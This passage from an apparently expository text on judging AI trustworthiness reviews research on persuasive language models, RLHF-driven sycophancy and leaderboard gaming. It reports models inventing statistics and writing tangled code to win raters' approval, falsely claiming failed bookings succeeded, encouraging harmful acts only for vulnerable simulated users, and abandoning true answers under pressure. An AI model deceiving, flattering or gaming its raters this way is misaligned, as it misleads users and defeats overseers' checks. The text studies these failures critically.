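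Conversation is often better at exposing an untrustworthy system than at clearing a trustworthy one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a long interrogation catches 20 per cent of untrustworthy systems in a lie about a checkable fact and wrongly accuses 1 per cent of trustworthy ones. If the questioner accuses a system of lying, the probability that it is trustworthy falls from 80 per cent to 17 per cent. If the système passes, the probability rises only to 83 per cent, because most untrustworthy systems pass too.

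How much a good conversation proves also depends on which quality the judge is testing. If the judge asks for a proof and the system supplies a correct one, that is evidence of mathematical competence, regardless of how the judge and the system feel about each other. Honesty is harder to establish through conversation because the judge has to know the truth or find it out independently. It is harder still to establish whether the system behaves the same when nobody is watching, because the judge is present for the whole conversation.

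## Are more persuasive systems more or less truthful?

If false claims put people off, the most persuasive AI systems will tend to be accurate, and persuasiveness will be evidence in a system's favour. But if people don't notice false claims, a system can make them without becoming less persuasive. To test this, researchers had language models argue about politics with thousands of people, measured how far each person's opinion moved, and checked whether the models' claims were true.

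The accuracy of individual claims is only part of truthfulness. A model that repeats a mistake from its training text is wrong, but it may not be deceiving anyone. A model that argues for one side can mislead people using only true claims, by leaving out those that favour the other side, and checking each claim would not reveal this.

### Measuring a change of mind

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader, and then rate their agreement again. Their ratings may change even without persuasion, because they have thought about the subject for a few minutes or read the question more carefully. Researchers therefore randomly assign some participants to a control group that has no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

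Suppose both groups start with an average rating of 45. If the control group ends at 46 and the other group at 56, the conversation has a persuasive effect of 10 percentage points. This is an average, so it could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that one person in five moved by 50.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. Nineteen language models argued for 707 political positions in conversations with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers chose the position, and the model argued for it whether or not that side had the better case.

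They also gave each model one of eight prompts. Some described techniques from research on persuasion, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or drawing out the listener's views before offering arguments. In the information prompt, they told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, and in the basic prompt, they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The prompts to appeal to moral values and to draw out the listener's views first did worse than the basic prompt.

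Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, known as claim density, mattered far more for persuasion than tailoring arguments to each person, which many people worry AI will do. Giving the models details such as a participant's age, party and reasons for their opinion added less than half a point. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Across the prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion.

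The researchers also trained systems specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a listener's mind. At each turn the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made the Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive. With it, a small Llama model was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is much larger and more expensive to run. Like training on human approval, this method selects replies for their effect on people, so it favors true replies only if people respond better to them.

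### What happened to accuracy

To check accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate. In the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, two professional fact-checkers tested this method on 198 messages. Their accuracy scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.84, which is good agreement. But all the messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the method may work less well on models that make different kinds of mistakes.

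Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 62 per cent under the information prompt and 78 per cent under the others. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell under the information prompt, from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. This happened even though the prompt asked for high-quality facts. The models may have run out of facts they could recall reliably and continued with ones they recalled less reliably.

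The table compares several ways in which Hackenburg and colleagues changed the models or their instructions. All figures are changes in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Information prompt | +2.3 (all models, compared with the basic prompt) | −16 (March 2025 GPT-4o, compared with the other prompts) |
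| Reward model added to Llama | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Llama instructed to use fabricated information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

Three of these changes clearly made models more persuasive, and all three made them less accurate. But when the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same training in conversation, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. How much accuracy a system loses, if any, therefore depends on how its developer makes it persuasive.

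The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, prompt and training. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness, and found an effect of 15.9 points. The AI made an average of 22.5 claims in these conversations, 30.0 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent across all conditions. The preprint gave slightly lower figures for the most persuasive conversations, 22.1 claims and 29.7 per cent.

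Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate of about five true claims and one false one in an ordinary conversation, and about sixteen true claims and seven false ones in a highly persuasive conversation. A listener therefore has more to check in the highly persuasive conversation before relying on any of it.

### Do the false claims do the persuading?

These results could mean that false claims persuade people better than true ones, perhaps because an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one. They could also mean that people are persuaded by the number of claims, and that models make more mistakes as they make more claims.

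Hackenburg and colleagues found more support for the second explanation. When they told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence by itself, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which might be too little to affect persuasion even if lies work very well. But the researchers also compared all the conditions in their experiments and found that, after controlling for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive.

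A false claim seems to persuade about as well as a true one. A developer could therefore make a persuasive system more honest, without making it less persuasive, by replacing its false claims with true ones. Deleting the false claims without replacing them might make the system less persuasive. If each claim is worth 0.3 points regardless of its truth, the seven false claims in a highly persuasive conversation contribute about two points. Someone who cares only about persuading people and has run out of true claims therefore has a reason to keep the false ones.

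### AI against expert persuaders

A human advocate might persuade just as well with fewer claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with three experiments on political opinions and one on donations to charity. Participants exchanged typed messages with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The six AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral subject.

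The human persuaders included ordinary people from Prolific, 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising company. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid time to research them. The best performers in every group could win cash prizes, up to £1,000 for the experts and tournament winners.

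| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | The AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the first two experiments, the researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader separately, and the best was four points behind the AI.

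Forty-three of the debaters then returned for coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more factual claims, but their effect on listeners rose by only one point, which could have been chance. The increase was only 1.6 claims per conversation, while the AI made about 37 claims per conversation.

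Limiting the AI reduced its persuasive advantage more than coaching the humans did. Its messages normally averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, but their ratings of its empathy and their own enjoyment fell much less.

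Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it delivers. That probably explains most of it, but the slowed AI was only as persuasive as the coached debaters even though it still made more than twice as many claims. The experiment also changed speed, length and number of claims together, so it cannot separate their effects. Long messages that arrive instantly may persuade partly because they leave people less time to think of objections.

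The rules of the conversation also contributed to the AI's lead. Human persuaders could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply, so they had to write every message from scratch. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be faster, though they would still need to find the right one.

### From opinions to donations

A participant can move a slider without meaning much by it, so the fourth experiment measured donations. The canvassers' company had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 and eighteen of the company's canvassers tried to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

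The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, because the arguments that change opinions are not always the ones that make people act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two earlier experiments on this. According to the later paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, those experiments showed that an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to take political action. Getting people to act may therefore require something other than adding more claims, and an evaluator who knows an AI's effect on opinions cannot assume a similar effect on behaviour.

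### Listeners who did not notice

After each conversation in the 2026 experiments, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues compared these ratings with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was only 0.05, so accuracy could account for just a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in suspicion. People who heard many false claims were barely more suspicious than people who heard few.

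Participants also felt they had learned a lot, and as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Similarly, the interviewers in the experiments by Dana and colleagues felt informed by random answers. People's feeling of having learned something seems to depend on how much they were told, and a persuasive model gives them a lot of information.

The measured correlation might be too low. Participants may have thought their partner was sincerely mistaken rather than lying, and the automatic fact-checker made errors that would hide part of any real connection. But even if these problems halved the correlation, the true figure would be 0.1, and accuracy would account for only 1 per cent of the variation in suspicion.

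This is a more direct warning for evaluators than the AI's lead over the debaters. A judge who talks to a system and reports that it seemed honest is relying on the same kind of impression. If the judge were no better at this than the participants, the report would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend less on its audience than on the people who build and deploy it.

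However, persuasive systems are not necessarily untruthful. In the same experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. All of them had the same general instruction to persuade by providing information, so an evaluator could not have identified the more accurate models from a high persuasion score.

### Persuading people of the truth

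Persuasive AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Over three rounds, the model answered each person with evidence against their particular theory, while a control group discussed something unrelated with it. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20 per cent, and the effect remained two months later.

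In 2026 *Science* attached a notice to the paper. Meagan Phelan's summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal, says that the authors inconsistently applied their criteria for including participants and that a coding error added extra rows to the public dataset. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the paper had won the association's Newcomb Cleveland Prize that February.

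Costello and colleagues posted corrected data in September 2026, covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The summary published with the data still gives a reduction of about 20 per cent that remained after two months. The errors are a reason to be careful with individual figures from the original paper, but the main result seems to hold.

Later studies also make it unlikely that the result was an accident of one dataset:

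- Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the method to some of the oldest conspiracy theories and attributed the effect mainly to the facts in the conversations.
- Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, in *Dialogues on Democracy*, used it to reduce false beliefs about stolen elections.
- *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* applied it to 789 American adults in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, when the theories were new.
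- ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the method worked whether they thought their partner was an AI or a human.

Several of these studies share authors with the original, so they are not fully independent checks. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out that most of the original participants still believed their theory afterwards, though less strongly. He thinks the psychological needs that draw people to such theories remain.

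The success of these conversations shows that a system can persuade people by giving them good evidence, but not that the evidence has to be good. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Costello and others, which found that language models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. An evaluator who saw only that listeners had changed their minds could not tell whether the system had given them good evidence.

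### How long the effect lasts

Most of the effect on political opinions fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 rated the political statements again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When they received another £1, people who had talked to the AI or the canvassers about Save the Children no longer gave detectably more than the control group.

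The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and the AI's remaining effect could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. But an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the experimenters. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would renew the effect, even though many people talk to chatbots every day.

A judge usually gives a verdict as soon as the conversation ends, when the system's influence is strongest. Asking for a second verdict some weeks later would be an easy way to see how much the first depended on that immediate influence, though the judge would also have forgotten some of the evidence by then.

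### How far the results apply to evaluators

Both sets of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used paid volunteers. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain objected that payment, consent forms and a briefing made the 2025 experiments unlike a real campaign, and that results from the United Kingdom may not hold in other countries. Few people would choose to debate policy with a chatbot for a quarter of an hour, so the effect outside the laboratory is probably smaller. But a judge in an evaluation, like these participants, is paid to concentrate, and may talk to a system for much longer.

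A model's advantage in citing facts also depends on the subject. Facts are relevant to almost any policy question, and few people know many of them, so a model can tell its listeners a lot that they don't know. It would have fewer facts to cite in an argument about whether it was conscious or deserved to be set free. Ava made very few claims that Caleb could check and relied on his feelings for her.

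All the conversations were in writing and between strangers. The canvassers had learned to canvass face to face and might do better when a listener can see and hear them, although Hackenburg and colleagues mention studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. A friend or a family doctor may also be more persuasive than any stranger, human or machine.

The participants were not trained evaluators, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who already knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, so knowledge of the subject seems to help a little. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system's claims are true would do better to extract them from the transcript and look them up, as the researchers did.

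## Do human ratings reward systems that please or mislead the rater?

In the persuasion experiments, listeners barely noticed false claims, but nobody trained a model on their opinions of its honesty. Companies that build chatbots do train on such opinions, collecting ratings of a model's answers from paid raters and users and adjusting the model to earn higher ratings. If raters prefer answers that sound right or agree with them, the training will produce more of those answers.

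### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. Most developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the choices. It gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer the higher one. With no gap the chance is 50 per cent, and with a gap of 1 it is 73 per cent.
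3. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from how it wrote before.

Developers need the reward model because the third step uses far more judgments than people could supply. But the reward model learns to favor whatever the raters favored, including answers they favored by mistake.

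The third step can also turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. Suppose that, given two equally good answers, raters choose the one that agrees with them 60 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical treatment, training multiplies the model's own odds of agreeing by 1.5 raised to a power that increases as the penalty gets weaker. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the power is 10, so a model that used to agree half the time would then agree about 98 per cent of the time.

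*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the same explanation for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Biased comparisons produce a biased reward model, and training with that reward model produces a model that agrees too much. The paper proposes changing that final training step so that the model cannot end up agreeing more than it did before, while staying as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced.

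Raters may accidentally reward empty or misleading language as well as agreement. In an experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80 per cent of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, far more than before. In a test where the model described goods for sale, it also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

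### Wrong answers that raters accepted

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at misleading real people. They gave small language models two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew which outputs were correct because three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers for each passage, and each programming problem came with about 34 tests.

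Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of this kind of argument, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two answers. For the programming task, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated a hurried rater by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

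| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest programming tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after training, but the models were hardly more accurate. On the questions about passages, guessing at random between the two answers would be wrong half the time, so the raters in the first row ended up doing worse than chance.

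After training, the model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs, so raters relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed only 27 per cent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent, but it was easier to read and often failed the first test a rater tried.

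Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Raters spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on outputs from before the training. Between 71 and 90 per cent of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the models were trained, so a few gullible people could not account for the result. Models rewarded for being correct improved at the tasks and misled raters far less often when they were wrong, so the fault was in what the training rewarded.

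How far the result applies depends heavily on the time limit. Raters had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which most people would need around fifteen minutes to read, so they had to rely partly on the model's argument. The models were also small and are now old, and the researchers did not compare raters of different skill. But many real ratings are hastier. Wen and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena's votes often come from anonymous, untrained users who spend perhaps a minute on each.

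Nobody had told these models to mislead anyone, which also made the behaviour harder to detect. The researchers tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model.

### Learning which users to mislead

A company can also train a model on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, warn that the model can then learn which tricks work on which users, because users tell it about themselves. A model usually knows nothing about a hired rater, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

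The researchers had language models play the users, because experimenting on real people in these situations would have been costly and possibly unethical. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to earn good ratings. In one setting, the user asked it to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Simulated users gave poor ratings when the model admitted this, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, simulated users described a wish to take drugs or commit violence and gave good ratings when the model encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them.

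The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and went on giving everyone else sensible advice. An evaluator who tested it by posing as 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 per cent chance of missing the vulnerable group. The trained model also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so those tests did not reveal the behaviour either.

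Williams and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was a subtler way to avoid a bad rating, and the filter did not catch it.

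The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers wrote the vulnerable users' personalities and decided what those users would reward, so the experiment shows what training can do with such users but doesn't measure how common they are. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports a much milder effect in a later experiment with biased users. A model's deception rate rose from 26.9 to 30.5 per cent when 10 per cent of the users were biased, and to 33.5 per cent when half were.

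### The advice that people prefer

People rate flattering advice more highly, at least when the alternative is criticism. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where most people had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages.

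In the third experiment, participants who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality than the other participants rated theirs. They trusted its ability 8 per cent more and its integrity 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

In the second experiment, participants who were told that an AI wrote the reply trusted it less, but it influenced their view of the dispute just as much. The study's senior author, the linguist Dan Jurafsky, said users know that models flatter them (Stanford University, 2026). However, they seem to be worse at recognising flattery in their own conversations. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that participants described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or honest about as often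 as they did the other model.

The experiments had no neutral model. The researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People may dislike being condemned by a chatbot, and might have been just as happy with a tactful answer that gave both sides. The preference for flattery is also fairly small. A developer could perhaps stop flattering users without losing many of them, but RLHF can turn a small preference into a strong tendency to flatter if nobody corrects for it.

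Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, approved of what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did, on average. The researchers then collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all by writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models cleared the writer in 51 per cent of cases. This figure is harder to interpret, because the models had to choose between two verdicts and random guessing would also have cleared about half of the writers.

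A better test presents the same dispute twice, once from each side. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever is asking. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses such pairs to test ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models, so nobody has to rate the answers for tone. It compares the chat apps that the public uses with the APIs that programmers and researchers use. According to its title, sycophancy differs between the two, so an evaluator who tests only through an API may misjudge what ordinary users see.

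*Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* study by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### Sycophancy under pressure in 2026

Current models often state the truth at first and abandon it when a user keeps objecting. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei et al., 2026) measured this with a language model playing a user who is confident, mistaken and impossible to convince. The simulated user asks one of 200 questions, half of which assume a false fact (for example, that traffic lights detect cars by their weight) and half a stereotype. It answers each reply with a new one-sentence objection, for up to 25 turns. The conversation counts as a collapse if the tested model asserts the false assumption in its own voice, without conditions.

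| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include 2 to 8 questions per model that the model did not answer correctly even at the start. The models still gave up many other answers under pressure. A five-turn test would have missed a large share of the collapses, including all of GPT-5.6 Terra's on stereotypes. Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, but people do have long conversations about beliefs that matter to them. Emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with the model weakening its position.

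Tang and colleagues also read the notes that some models write before they answer. In 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses they analysed, the notes still contained the correct position. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek wrote in its notes that agreeing would be a lie and that it would add a correction, but its reply agreed without one. Such notes do not always reliably explain why a model answers as it does, but they make it unlikely that the models had simply forgotten the truth or been talked out of it.

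It is harder to say how much of this comes from human ratings. Tang and colleagues compared three versions of a small open model, Olmo-3-7B. The version without further training endorsed 8 per cent of the stereotypes, while the two trained versions endorsed 44 and 62 per cent. This fits the idea that training a model to be a good assistant teaches it to give in, but the untrained version may have endorsed fewer stereotypes because it mostly repeated itself and hardly engaged with the user.

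*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. Anthropic used an automated audit with about 4,000 investigations per model. These scores are compatible with the collapse rates of other models because the audit measured unprompted praise, agreement and apology, rather than what happens after twenty objections.

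### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

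The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, including to the model's use of memory, we cannot tell from its account how much the ratings contributed.

Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and the results of the company's standard tests looked good. None of those tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from those the company wanted.

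Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off when they talked to it. The company released it anyway because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had noticed something in conversation that did not show up in the ratings or the standard tests. They knew how the model was supposed to behave and had talked to many earlier versions, while a user giving a thumbs-up was mostly reporting whether one answer was pleasant or useful.

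In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat such problems as a reason to delay the release, even when users' ratings are good.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from the votes, using the same kind of formula as a reward model. Companies quote these scores when they announce new models.

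In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and quoted a score near the top of the LMArena leaderboard for one of them, Maverick. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, which wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version that people could download ranked far lower when LMArena added it. LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model.

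*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), published later that month, argued that the problem was wider. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4, and that a few companies could do this and withdraw any scores they didn't like. The highest of many scores is likely to have been raised by chance. If 27 variants were equally good and chance typically moved a score by 10 points, the highest would on average be about 20 points too high, although new votes after the release would gradually correct this.

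The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from the site. A company can use this data to train its models to handle the kinds of question visitors ask and give the kinds of answer they like. In the study's experiment, training on a limited amount of this data improved results on a related test by up to 112 per cent.

Arena replied that the evidence did not support some of the study's claims. It said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest laboratories often have several of the best. The researchers had an interest too, since they say in a passage Willison quotes that they began the study after noticing that their own model, Aya Expanse, appeared less often than commercial competitors' models. Neither side's interest settles whether private testing was fair, but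 visitors who saw only the published ranking could not have known about it.

LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, tried to separate what an answer says from how it looks. *Does style matter?* (2024) describes its method, called style control, which adds the length and formatting of the answers to the ranking formula. Suppose one model beats another in 75 of 100 votes, odds of 3 to 1, and usually writes longer answers. If votes across the site show that such a difference in length multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 1.5, the formula divides the model's odds by 1.5. That leaves odds of 2 to 1, so the model would be expected to win about 67 of 100 votes if the answers were equally long. The ranking changed when LMSYS made this adjustment for every model.

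In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended style control to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds. They acknowledge that positive answers might tend to be better, in which case the adjustment would remove credit for some real merit. The same applies to length, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Style control can also only adjust for features that someone has thought to count, so it does nothing about a short, plainly formatted answer that is wrong or flatters the reader.

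### Machines as raters

Developers increasingly use a language model as the rater, because it is cheap and its ratings don't degrade with fatigue. Several of the studies above did this. Cheng and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o to sort answers by whether they expressed approval of the user's actions. Checks against human raters showed that it could tell open approval from open disapproval, but not implicit approval from a neutral answer. The researchers left the unclear answers out of their main results, which on the general advice questions reduced 3,027 answers to a median of 885 per model.

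In *SPINE*, Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each model had collapsed. A person independently labelled 100 of the replies and agreed with it on 88. That level of agreement is enough to show that collapses are common, but not to rank two models whose rates are close. Claude Sonnet 5 was also one of the models tested, and Tang and colleagues warn that it may have judged its own replies too leniently.

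Agreement between two model judges can be less reassuring than it looks. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5,000 responses for sycophancy, and their scores correlated at 0.95. But each correctly identified which of five kinds of behaviour a response showed only about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Claude's average score was also about three times GPT-4o-mini's for responses from a condition meant to prevent sycophancy. Two models that learned from similar text and ratings may make the same mistakes, as human judges with a shared weakness may.

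The form of an answer can sway model judges too. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to identify the human one or the machine one. A model with this tendency might also overrate long answers when judging quality. Style control is meant to remove a similar bias from human votes. If training uses a model judge, as in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, the trained model may learn whatever manipulation the judge overlooks.

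A model judge is most useful when the question is narrow and someone has checked its answers against careful human ones. "Did this reply assert that traffic lights weigh cars?" is much easier to answer than "Is this a good reply?", and the reply's charm is less likely to affect the answer.

### What careful raters can do

Human ratings still have value. OpenAI describes users' ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ratings are also the most direct evidence of whether people find an answer clear, kind or useful, and no list of correct answers could replace them for this. They become misleading when a developer treats them as evidence that the answer is true or the advice is good.

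People also supplied the correct answers in the study by Wen and colleagues. They read the passages with no time limit, and several of them answered each question. The raters who did badly had the same passages but only three minutes. More time alone may not be enough, though. The people whose verdicts were behind the first reward model in the table also had no time limit, but they judged answers by the arguments for them, and the model trained on those verdicts misled later raters badly. Extra time probably helps most when raters have something to check an answer against.

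Careful ratings are too expensive to collect for every answer, but a developer could have experts check a random sample at each stage of training. If the share of answers that quick raters approve rises while the share that experts find correct does not, the model is getting better at winning approval without getting better at the task.

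## What can evaluators examine besides the conversation?

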